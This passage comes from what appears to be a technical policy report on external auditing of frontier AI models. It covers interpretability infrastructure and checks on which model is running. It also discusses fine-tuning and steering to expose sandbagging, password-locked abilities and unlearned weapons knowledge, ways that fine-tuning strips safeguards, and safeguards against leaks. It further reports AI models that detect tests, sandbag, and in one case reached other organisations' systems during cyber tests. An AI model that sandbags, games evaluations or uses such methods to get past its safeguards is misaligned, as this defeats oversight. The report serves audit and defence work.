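A frontier model also has to run on many chips at once. Suppose four chips each compute part of an MLP's output, and the four parts are then summed. If the auditor's code adds a steering vector v on every chip before the sum, the result includes 4v instead of v. If it adds v on only one chip after the sum, the chips continue with different versions of the residual stream. NDIF avoids both problems by assembling the complete vector, running the researcher's operations on it and splitting it up again, so the researcher can write code as if there were one chip. *vLLM-Lens* steers on every chip after the sum and reads activations from only one, because all the chips hold the same values by then.

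These methods already work on large models. On 16 chips, *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples from Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes. Auditors can't always study a small model in place of a large one. Read and colleagues, whose 2026 work *vLLM-Lens* cites, found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models.

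The plugin works only with the residual stream, so it is less flexible than NNsight, which can reach any part of a model written in PyTorch, a common programming framework. A developer that uses another framework, or its own private serving software, would have to build an equivalent. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes the work needed to apply standard techniques to Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model, even though its weights are public.

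Auditors would also need help from the developer's engineers. *vLLM-Lens* reports that vLLM's plugin system is poorly documented and that AI coding agents struggled to reason about its internals, even though all of vLLM's code is open. An auditor of a closed system can't read the code, so an engineer at the developer has to explain why a request failed or which name refers to which part of the model. A small practice model with the same layer names and random weights would reduce that work. NDIF recommends a similar workflow, in which researchers develop an experiment on a small model locally and then run the same code on a large one.

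### How much freedom the code should have

NNsight has moved towards free-form code since 2024. In June 2025, NDIF announced a version that could run any code inside the block that defines an intervention. The current version, released in November 2026, runs ordinary Python in step with the forward pass. Free-form code makes unusual experiments easier to write but is harder to secure. A server can compare a graph with a list of permitted operations before running any of them, whereas ordinary Python can open files or contact other machines.

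Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had made this objection to Garçon. They argued that because its users could run arbitrary code, sharing one copy of a model among them was unsafe, so each user needed an expensive separate copy. NNsight's documentation now lists the Python modules permitted for remote use. Such a list is a weak barrier on its own, since PyTorch, which nearly every experiment needs, can read and write files. It can also block harmless work, such as an analysis that depends on an unlisted statistics package. A developer with only a few auditors could afford a separate copy of the model for each of them, which NDIF cannot. If each copy ran on a machine with no network connection and no other confidential files, the auditor's code could be nearly unrestricted, and the developer would mainly have to control what leaves the machine.

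An approved list of operations is easier to defend, but how much it protects depends on how broad it is. The 2024 version of NNsight covered 217 basic PyTorch operations, which were enough for almost any experiment but also let a program return any value it could access. A broad list therefore protects the machine better than it protects the model. A narrow list, such as one that only allows reading the residual stream and adding vectors to it, protects both better but brings back the limits of a fixed interface.

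In the third arrangement, the auditor submits a script and the developer's staff review and run it. This needs no new software and suits experiments too unusual for any list. But it is slow, because experiments rarely work the first time and the auditor uses each result to choose the next test. If each review takes a day, 15 experiments would take three working weeks. The staff also see the tests in advance and can influence which ones go ahead.

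| | Free-form code | Approved operations | Scripts run by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible experiments | Nearly all | Those the list can express | Those the staff accept |
| Time between experiments | Seconds to hours | Seconds to hours | Perhaps days |
| Protection of the machine | Isolation | Check before running | Human review |
| Who can see the test | Developer, unless the system hides it | Developer, unless the system hides it | Developer's staff |
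| Main cost to the developer | Separate copies of the model | Building and extending the list | Staff time |

A developer could sensibly combine the two approaches. Auditors would use approved operations for routine patching and steering, and submit a script when an experiment needs something else. If several auditors submit scripts for the same purpose, the developer can add an operation for it to the approved list.

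### Which model is running

An auditor who runs code remotely sees only what the server returns. Tlaie and Farrell list manipulation as a threat to remote evaluation, and they treat verifying a computation's inputs and verifying its outputs as separate technical problems.

The model on the research server may differ from the product even if the developer is honest. It could be an earlier checkpoint, as in Anthropic's steering experiments on Mythos Preview, or store its weights at a different numerical precision. It may also lack the product's system prompt and filters. The auditor should ask for a written list of such differences and run the unmodified model on both systems before intervening.

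The set of logit vectors a model can produce, which Finlayson and colleagues use as a signature, would be a good test of the model's identity. A program on the research server could compute it easily, but the auditor also needs log-probabilities from the product, and the most capable products no longer return them. The auditor can compare answers instead. Suppose the auditor finds on the research server that the model, with reasoning off, picks "seven" with probability 0.30 when asked for a number from one to ten. If the product picks it with probability 0.35 under the same system prompt and settings, about 700 samples from the product would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking many such questions would make the test more sensitive. For models that always reason first, the auditor has to sample from both systems.

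Matching answers show only that the two models behave alike on those questions. A developer could remove a dangerous behaviour from the research copy and leave nearly everything else unchanged. If the behaviour appears only with a trigger, a comparison that never uses the trigger would probably not reveal the change.

A stronger test would compare the weights themselves. The developer could publish a hash of the weights, a short string that changes if any weight changes, and the auditor's program could recalculate it on the server. But a developer who controls the machine can make it return the expected string whatever model is running. Preventing this requires hardware attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of what it is running, and the product's servers would have to provide the same proof.

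### Whether the results are genuine

An auditor can include interventions with known correct results among the real experiments. Replacing an activation with itself should change nothing. Replacing the whole residual stream after one layer, at every token position, with the values from a clean run of the same length should reproduce the clean run's output, a patching effect of 1. A server that ignored the auditor's changes or made them at the wrong layer would fail the second test. These checks are good at exposing software errors but offer less protection against deliberate fraud, because a developer could run them correctly and falsify other results.

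Repeating a random selection of the experiments gives better protection. If the developer has altered a fraction f of the results, the chance that k random repeats miss every alteration is (1 − f)ᵏ. With 5% of the results altered, 60 repeats would miss them all less than 5% of the time. This assumes that the repeats are trustworthy and that unaltered runs give the same or nearly the same result each time. Software that altered a result once could do so again on the same server, so the auditor should supervise the repeats, for instance while working on site.

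Spot checks also require detailed results. If the program returns only an overall refusal rate, the developer could falsify the result by changing one number, and the auditor would have to repeat the whole experiment to check it. With a separate result for each prompt, the auditor can check a sample, but the developer has to let more information leave the server.

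## Fine-tuning interfaces and full access to the weights

Patching and steering don't change a model's weights, so their effects end with the run. Training does change the weights. An auditor can use it as an intervention by training the model on chosen examples and then testing which behaviours have appeared or disappeared. For example, a model that fails every exercise in a test of hacking skills may lack the skills or may be sandbagging. If it solves most of the exercises after training on five worked solutions, it probably had the skills already, because five solutions are too few to teach much hacking.

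This kind of fine-tuning experiment tests what a model can do rather than what it would do by default. The model that refused 200 requests for help with cyberattacks would probably start helping after training on a few compliant answers, whether it had refused because of its safety training or because it recognised that it was being tested.

### What a fine-tuning interface allows

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor uploads prompts x with the desired responses y, and the service returns an altered model that the auditor can query. The service adjusts the weights θ to reduce

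loss = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

which makes the desired responses more likely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* classes this as grey-box access if the auditor supplies only the data, and as white-box access if the auditor also supplies the loss function. It asks for "unfiltered" fine-tuning. A service that rejects dangerous training examples would block many tests of dangerous abilities.

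With a custom loss, the auditor can penalise changes to the model's answers to ordinary prompts, so that a new behaviour is less likely to be a side effect of general damage. The auditor can also use a form of reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without supplying any. This suits tasks where checking a solution is easier than writing one.

### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

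Researchers test these methods on models in which they have hidden an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On coding and maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one category of maths problem also unlocked the others.

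Poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked model's ability, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning worked only if the locked model sometimes answered correctly. On maths, the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward. Auditors could face both problems when testing for an ability that exceeds human experts', because nobody can write good demonstrations of it and a model that always fails produces no correct answers to reward.

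*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on models with hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could reveal hidden abilities but adding a steering vector could not, and only fine-tuning worked on coding tasks. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

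Le and colleagues dispute the finding on steering. They set the activation's component along a direction to its value when the model answers honestly, rather than adding a vector. In one small model, this component was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the component reached roughly +31. Erasing the component, which sets it to 0, therefore recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy, while setting it to the honest value recovered nearly all. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions and matched fine-tuning on every model. On three models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

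An auditor with write access to activations may therefore not need to train the model. But Le and colleagues took the honest value for these locks from runs with the password, which a real auditor would not have. They suggest that a few examples of honest answers could replace the password. Their method also failed on models protected by circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the activations on forbidden topics in every forward pass. Fine-tuning remains the more general test because it has undone circuit breaking in other experiments.

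### Tampering compared with prompting

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well prompts and changes to a model's internals recover knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. They applied eight "unlearning" methods to the open model Llama 3 8B to suppress knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They took several checkpoints per method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model with five methods that change the prompt and six "model tampering" methods that change activations or weights.

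The table gives scores on four-choice biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, for the original model and four of the methods. The last column measures how well the model converses.

| Model | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 78% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 76% |
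| Representation Rerouting (circuit breaking) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 76% |
| Representation Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% | 68% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 12% |

An auditor limited to prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking had removed almost all the knowledge, but tampering brought most of it back. Only the last method resisted tampering well, and it left a model that could barely hold a conversation. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 updates and 128 examples. A single update on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

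Che and colleagues also studied what tampering can predict about a product that users can only prompt. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack whose details they kept from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might extract, but not a strict upper limit, because prompt attacks did better on a few models.

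The fine-tuning data consisted of biology papers. The models may have recovered suppressed knowledge, or they may have learned some of the answers from the papers.

### Was the ability hidden or newly taught?

Whether fine-tuning revealed a hidden ability or taught a new one matters most for a closed model that customers cannot fine-tune. A hidden ability could appear in the product through a jailbreak or when the model stops sandbagging. An ability the auditor taught exists only in the auditor's altered version, so reporting it as the product's would be a false alarm.

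Fine-tuning on very little data helps auditors detect sandbagging, but it can also improve models that are not sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues fine-tuned models on one correct demonstration of each task. This restored the full performance of both models that had learned to sandbag. It also raised an honest model's score on hard science questions by 10 percentage points. The honest model may have had some ability that ordinary prompts did not bring out. So even when training reveals an existing ability, the model may not have been withholding it.

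Models can also learn a lot from one example. Several learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly from a single game, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by repeating the moves it had been shown. In a hacking test, one sandbagging model gained 35 points from a single demonstration, but its password added only 13. Treating the whole gain as hidden ability would have overstated the sandbagging.

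A better control tests the model on something the training examples could not have taught it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did this with facts such as the years of twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing when one event happened does not reveal the year of an unrelated one, so correct answers on the remaining fifth must come from information still in the weights. They measured

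recovery = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

and found recovery of at least 88% for every unlearning method they tried on knowledge from pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), provided the method had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. A recovery of zero is not the natural baseline, though. If the original model scores 80% on four-choice questions, pure guessing gives a recovery of 25/80, or 31%.

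Deeb and Roger also explain that the number of training steps is weak evidence by itself, because nobody knows how many steps a model without the information would need and some defences are designed to slow fine-tuning. Their control works for facts but is harder to apply to skills. An auditor could train a model to exploit one kind of software flaw and test it on another, but a model that hid nothing can also generalise from one to the other. Taylor and colleagues saw this kind of generalisation in an honest model, which gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks after training on one coding solution.

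Fine-tuning on unrelated data removes the risk of teaching the model the answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the suppressed knowledge returned. If the knowledge does not return, the result is harder to interpret, because unrelated text may be too weak to undo the suppression. *BLUR* (2025) found that retraining recovers more unlearned knowledge when the new data overlaps more with what the developer removed. An auditor could therefore start with unrelated text and move gradually closer to the topic, noting when the knowledge returns.

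O'Brien and colleagues also built the most informative comparison, a model that never learned the topic. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and training on Wikipedia left their scores unchanged. Che and colleagues had drawn on the same collection of biology papers and needed only 16 steps. The models differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that those 16 steps mostly restored old knowledge.

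The format of the test still matters. One attack on the activations raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on questions without answer options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for choosing among the options, which an auditor could mistake for knowledge of biology.

Training a twin of a frontier model without data on the topic would require repeating pretraining, which is far too expensive for an audit. The auditor could instead give the same fine-tuning to an older or smaller model that clearly lacks the ability. If five solutions to hacking exercises help both models equally, the models probably learned something from them. If the solutions help only the audited model, hidden ability becomes more likely, although a more capable model may also learn faster. The auditor could also test a checkpoint from before safety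 training, because any ability it shows openly cannot have come from the auditor's fine-tuning.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learned from its training data. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and let L be the final model's average loss on new examples. For n training examples,

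excess description length = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − nL

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-choice questions, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both reach 0.2 bits by the end of 100 examples. The first reaches 0.2 after two examples, so its excess is (2 × 2 + 98 × 0.2) − 20 = 3.6 bits. The second improves steadily, with an average loss of 1.1 bits, so its excess is 110 − 20 = 90 bits. The first needed far less information from the data, as one would expect if it already had the ability.

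Donoway and colleagues report that the excess per example falls steadily as the dataset grows if training reveals an existing ability, but rises at first if training teaches a new one. When they shuffled the answers at random, the excess dropped to nearly zero, so the measure does not just reflect the amount of training. A model that is only learning the answer format can distort the measure, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. The measure also depends on the training settings, and they have developed it only for supervised fine-tuning. Auditors could compute it without access to the weights if a fine-tuning service reported the losses.

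The training method alone does not show whether fine-tuning drew out a capability the model already had or created a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that demonstrations can give a model behaviours it could not have produced before, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it could already do. An audit report should therefore describe the training data and the controls, as well as the scores before and after fine-tuning.

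### What complete access adds

A fine-tuning service computes gradients but usually doesn't return them to the user. With full access, the auditor can compute the gradient of any output with respect to any weight or activation. The auditor can then search for a small change to the activations that turns a refusal into an answer, as Che and colleagues did in some of their attacks. Tlaie and Farrell add that unusual gradient patterns can expose backdoors, and that gradients can show which parts of an input most affect a decision.

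Complete access also lets auditors train their own tools for studying the model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from the list:

f = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Df

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts E, b and D to make ĥ close to h while keeping few features active. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as "this is a test". The auditor does not have to choose the concepts in advance.

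A transcoder uses similar features to predict an MLP's output from its input. If the auditor replaces every MLP with a transcoder, it becomes easier to trace how one feature contributes to another, such as how signs of a test might lead to a refusal. Researchers call such a path a circuit. The replacement model only approximates the original, so the auditor should confirm any circuit by patching or ablating the original model.

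Training these tools takes a lot of data. At a width of 8,192 and two bytes per number, a billion tokens produce about 16 terabytes of activations for one layer, or 1.3 petabytes for 80 layers, so the training has to run close to the model. Training them may not be worthwhile if the auditor already knows what to look for. In Le and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, a sparse autoencoder recovered 74% of the accuracy lost to sandbagging, while directions computed from simple averages recovered 88%.

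Direct weight edits can make an intervention permanent. If a matrix W produces a vector that joins the residual stream, and v is a direction of length one, the edit

W ← W − v(vᵀW)

stops that matrix from writing anything along v. After the same edit to the token lookup table and to every matrix and constant that writes to the stream, no layer can represent the concept along v. The effect is the same as erasing the direction at every layer during each forward pass, so the edit makes no new experiment possible. But it is practical for agents, because every model call in a long task then uses the edited weights, with no steering that software might fail to apply.

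Cruder edits are less reliable. Some researchers add random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt sandbagging more than ability, but the method failed on all eleven of Le and colleagues' password-locked models.

Checkpoints let the auditor find out when a behaviour entered the model. If θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights before and after a stage of training, the auditor can test mixtures of the two:

θ = θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀)

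An auditor who has the weights from before and after a training stage can interpolate between the two checkpoints, with λ = 0 giving the earlier one and λ = 1 the later one. If a behaviour appears as λ rises, it depends on changes made in that stage. The auditor can also copy the changes into the earlier checkpoint one layer at a time to see which layers matter. A mixture may behave unlike either checkpoint, so it needs its own test of general ability.

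With complete access, auditors can also write their own software. They do not have to wait for the developer to add an operation, and they can check that an intervention happened where they intended.

### Holding a copy or using the model on site

An auditor could run all of these experiments with what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, or with unrestricted use of a machine on the developer's premises. Neither involves taking a copy of the weights, which matters mainly for the auditor's independence.

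| What the auditor wants | Unrestricted use on site | Own copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, autoencoders, weight edits | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison of checkpoints | If the developer supplies them | If the developer supplies them |
| Tests the developer cannot observe | Only with special protections | Yes |
| New experiments after access ends | No | Yes |
| Repeating results on hardware the auditor controls | No | Yes |
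| Proof that the product runs the same model | No | No |

The last row applies even to an auditor with a perfect copy, because the product still runs on the developer's servers. A copy does prevent the developer from altering experimental results before they reach the auditor. Supervised on-site work can also reduce that risk. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the preferred format, but not yet feasible.

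### Hardware, skill and the risk of a lost copy

Most developers of closed frontier models do not publish their models' sizes, but Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, gives some idea of the hardware needed. At two bytes each, its weights fill two terabytes, or the memory of 15 H200 chips. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights also has to store gradients and optimizer state, which typically brings the total to 16 bytes per weight. That is 16 terabytes, or about 114 chips. Training only a LoRA adapter needs far less memory.

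The compute required also depends on the experiment. O'Brien and colleagues' long fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. If the time grew in proportion to size, the same attacks on a trillion-parameter model would take roughly 4,900 chip-hours. A test with 16 updates would take a small fraction of that, so auditors could run many short tests and perhaps one long control.

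Skill matters because a failed attempt at fine-tuning may reflect a poor choice of settings. Deeb and Roger tried a range of learning rates for each model and kept the best. Auditors also need enough time. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had 80 person-hours for the phase with training access, which ran out before they trained on tasks that involved tools. They missed a sandbagging model that this training would probably have exposed.

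The most serious risk of giving auditors their own copy of the weights is that it may leak. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are public. The tampering results suggest that a thief could also fine-tune away the safeguards. If five auditors each had an independent 1% chance of losing their copy, the chance of at least one loss would be about 5%. Since almost every experiment can run on site, that is a large risk to take for the extra independence, at least for the most capable closed models.

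### Open-weight models as a testing ground

Outsiders already have complete access to open-weight models and need nobody's permission. All the experiments in this section on hidden or suppressed abilities used such models, and several teams released their altered versions so that others could practise on them.

For the safety of these models, it matters less whether fine-tuning revealed a hidden ability or taught a new one. If fine-tuning on 100 examples produces a dangerous ability, any user with the same examples can produce it too. An audit before release should therefore include fine-tuning. Che and colleagues point out that Meta did not mention tampering attacks in its published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

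The methods probably carry over to closed models better than the numerical results do. Che and colleagues studied versions of a single small model, and Taylor and colleagues' two sandbagging models shared a base model. Password locks may be unusually easy to undo, because researchers normally add them in a brief final stage of training. When Greenblatt and colleagues built a lock into a tiny model from the start of training, unlocking it took two to four times as much data. A model that sandbags through its own reasoning might also resist training in ways that a password-locked model does not.

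Le and colleagues also had mixed results. Their method worked on models that had learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning, without a password. But prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced sandbagging along a different direction in the activations. An auditor therefore could not assume that a direction found in an open model has the same meaning in a closed one.

With a fine-tuning interface, an auditor can check how well the test works on the closed model itself. The auditor can fine-tune the model to hide a harmless ability behind a password, then ask a colleague who does not know the password to recover the ability. If the colleague cannot recover it, finding no dangerous abilities in the same model is weak evidence that it has none.

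## What auditors could leak and how to prevent it

A copy of the weights is the most damaging thing an auditor could leak. But an auditor who only steers the model on the developer's machines may still learn how it is built and which changes switch off its refusals, and could leak that too. The auditor's tests also need to stay secret, because a developer who knew them in advance could train the model to pass them.

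### What each side needs to protect

Anyone who obtains the weights has a working model and can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Architecture and training methods are valuable mainly because they could help a competitor build its next model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. By that estimate, stealing a method that halves the compute saves a competitor about eight months, and the method loses value as others catch up.

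An auditor also learns where the safeguards are weak. Anyone can immediately use a leaked jailbreak prompt on the public product, but a steering direction that suppresses refusals is of little use to ordinary customers because they cannot modify the model's activations.

Auditors need to keep their own test prompts, methods and scoring rules secret. If the prompts end up in training data, later scores mean little, and prompts about weapons or hacking may be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk of cheating to the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which would have been hard to do without detailed knowledge of the procedure. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout, so it would not need software to detect the test.

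Auditors have more to keep secret when they run causal interventions. A developer who saw the prompt pairs used to find the direction for "this is a test" could train the model until those pairs no longer produced a useful direction. The model might still recognise tests and represent that in some other way.

Bucknall and colleagues call this conflict a mutual privacy problem. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other party, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The problem arises when

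P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In the audit of the model that refused 200 requests for help with cyberattacks, the activations belong to the first overlap. The auditor's prompts belong to the second overlap if the developer insists on watching the auditor's work. The developer may want to watch even if it has no interest in the prompts, because watching is the simplest way to check that the auditor stays within the agreed limits.

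Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals for secure access protect only the developer. They also consider the case for letting developers see an auditor's tests. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give much of this help by sharing more information about the model. That seems right for most technical advice, though an auditor may still have to show an engineer a failing experiment to get it working.

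### How secrets escape

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out the most detailed threat model for outside evaluators. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, which RUSI, a British defence think tank, organised with support from Google. Secrets can leak through a dishonest auditor, a hacked auditor, carelessness, or people carrying know-how from one developer to another.

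Evaluators, or people close to them, have already been involved in several incidents. In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment, and nothing in the report suggests that the group obtained the model's weights.

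Outsiders have also attacked evaluators. METR (2026), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March. The key worked only for public models, but the attackers used AI credits worth about $600,000 (The Hacker News, 2026). In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident gave anyone sensitive information, but treats both as near misses. A stolen key with permission to read activations or remove safeguards could have done much more harm.

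The best-known leak of model weights resulted from carelessness. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the complete model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

A careless evaluator can also harm people outside the audit. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which models taking cybersecurity tests reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that one outside vendor was involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Cutting a test machine off from the internet therefore protects other organisations as well as the developer's secrets.

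Know-how is harder to trace, because an auditor can remember a training method without copying a file. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee, whom US prosecutors charged with economic espionage, as an example of stolen technical knowledge. The case shows that the risk is real, though it involved a developer's employee rather than an auditor.

### Which access creates which risk

Hurel and colleagues rate seven types of access against their risk categories. They call a risk high when the access is a primary means of causing the harm, and medium when it makes the harm meaningfully easier. Four of the types matter most here:

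| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its capabilities | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Writing to internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |

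The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They consider writing to internals the most dangerous type of access overall, but their category covers changes to both activations and weights. Steering changes activations only during a request, and fine-tuning harms users only if the altered weights reach the product. A developer can remove most of the tampering risk by giving the auditor a separate copy of the model on the developer's machines and deleting it afterwards. The auditor could still use the copy to get dangerous answers, so the high rating for bypassing safeguards remains justified.

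Stolen credentials and access that outlasts the audit make every other risk worse. Hardware security keys are an inexpensive defence against the first, and automatic expiry dates against the second.

For the weights, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that Hurel and colleagues cite, defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
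| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state-level attackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The weights are only as secure as the least secure place that stores them. If a developer at SL3 sends a copy to an auditor at SL2, a cybercrime group that could not have broken into the developer may be able to steal the model from the auditor. Remote execution keeps the weights at SL3, provided the auditor's interface does not give attackers a new way in. The auditor's programs can still send out data, so the developer also has to decide how much to allow.

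### How much data may leave

A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte. If the system lets out at most 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to remove them all. An activation vector of width 16,000, at two bytes per number, takes 32 kilobytes for each token at each layer. A million tokens over 100 layers therefore produce

32 KB × 1,000,000 × 100 = 3.2 TB

which is more than three times the size of the weights. A cap that protects the weights also prevents the auditor from exporting activations in bulk, so the analysis has to run inside the developer's system.

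| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 GB a day | Time at 10 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights | 1 TB | 1,000 days | 274 years |
| Activations for a million tokens, 100 layers | 3.2 TB | 3,200 days | 877 years |
| Activations for a million tokens, one layer | 32 GB | 32 days | 8.8 years |
| One steering direction for each of 100 layers | 3.2 MB | Under a day | Under a day |
| Text of 200 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each | About 8 MB | Under a day | Under a day |
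| A description of the architecture | A few KB | Under a day | Under a day |

Most audits could work within the lower daily export cap. The auditor could export the transcripts one day and the steering directions the next, without exporting the raw activations.

A thief could cut the 1,000 days to 500 by storing each weight in half a byte, with some loss of quality. If the thief also controlled five auditors' accounts, each with an allowance of 1 gigabyte a day, the time would fall further, to 100 days. The cap should therefore be set per model, across all accounts.

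A cap of 1 gigabyte a day is also far too high for text. At about four bytes per token, it would allow out 250 million tokens a day, which a competitor could use to train an imitation of the model. Hurel and colleagues count this as a form of model theft and cite OpenAI's statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done it through ordinary queries. Even the lower cap does not protect small secrets, such as a jailbreak or the number of layers, so the developer must also control what kind of data leaves.

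### Locked rooms and isolated machines

The simplest arrangement is for the auditor to work in a supervised room on the developer's own computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "clean rooms" for isolated physical or digital spaces where people can analyse sensitive information with less risk of exposing it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe similar practices elsewhere in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. In US patent cases, experts read source code on secured computers and take no copies away, and every inspection is logged. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms at the banks they inspect, with read-only access to the relevant systems.

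An auditor running causal interventions needs more than read-only access. The developer can provide this access safely by putting a separate copy of the model on a machine that isn't connected to the internet or the product. Such a machine runs at full speed, and the main burdens on the developer are supervision, vetting and staff time. Charnock and colleagues expect much of this work to overlap with the routine for new employees.

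Auditors can already work on a machine the developer owns, and this setup is good at stopping outside hackers and accidental copying. But it protects the developer better than the auditor, because the developer can record everything the auditor types. The auditor also has no proof of which model is running.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing protects data from the owner of the machine that processes it. A chip with this feature can run a program in an enclave, an isolated environment whose memory the hardware encrypts. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the protection should hold even if an attacker has taken over the machine's operating system.

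Encryption alone does not show the auditor what the enclave is doing, so the chip also produces a signed statement called an attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes a certificate for that key. As the enclave starts, the system computes a hash of each layer of software. The chip then signs

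report = (software hashes, fresh random number, public key for the connection)

The person checking the report supplies the random number, which shows that the report is not an old one. The public key ties the encrypted connection to that enclave. The auditor compares the hashes with those of software they have inspected, and sends the secret prompts only if the hashes match. The developer makes the same check before sending the weights.

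Attestation proves which software is running on a genuine chip, but not that the software is safe. A program could pass the check and still send the prompts to the developer, so someone the auditor trusts has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the attested hashes. Attestation identifies the weights only if the program hashes them too. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which enclaves publish signed results to a public registry, so that users can check whether they are talking to the audited model.

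The guarantee also depends on the hardware maker. If the secret numbers leak, an attacker could forge reports. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology cannot secure an entire system by itself.

### A trial on a Gemini model

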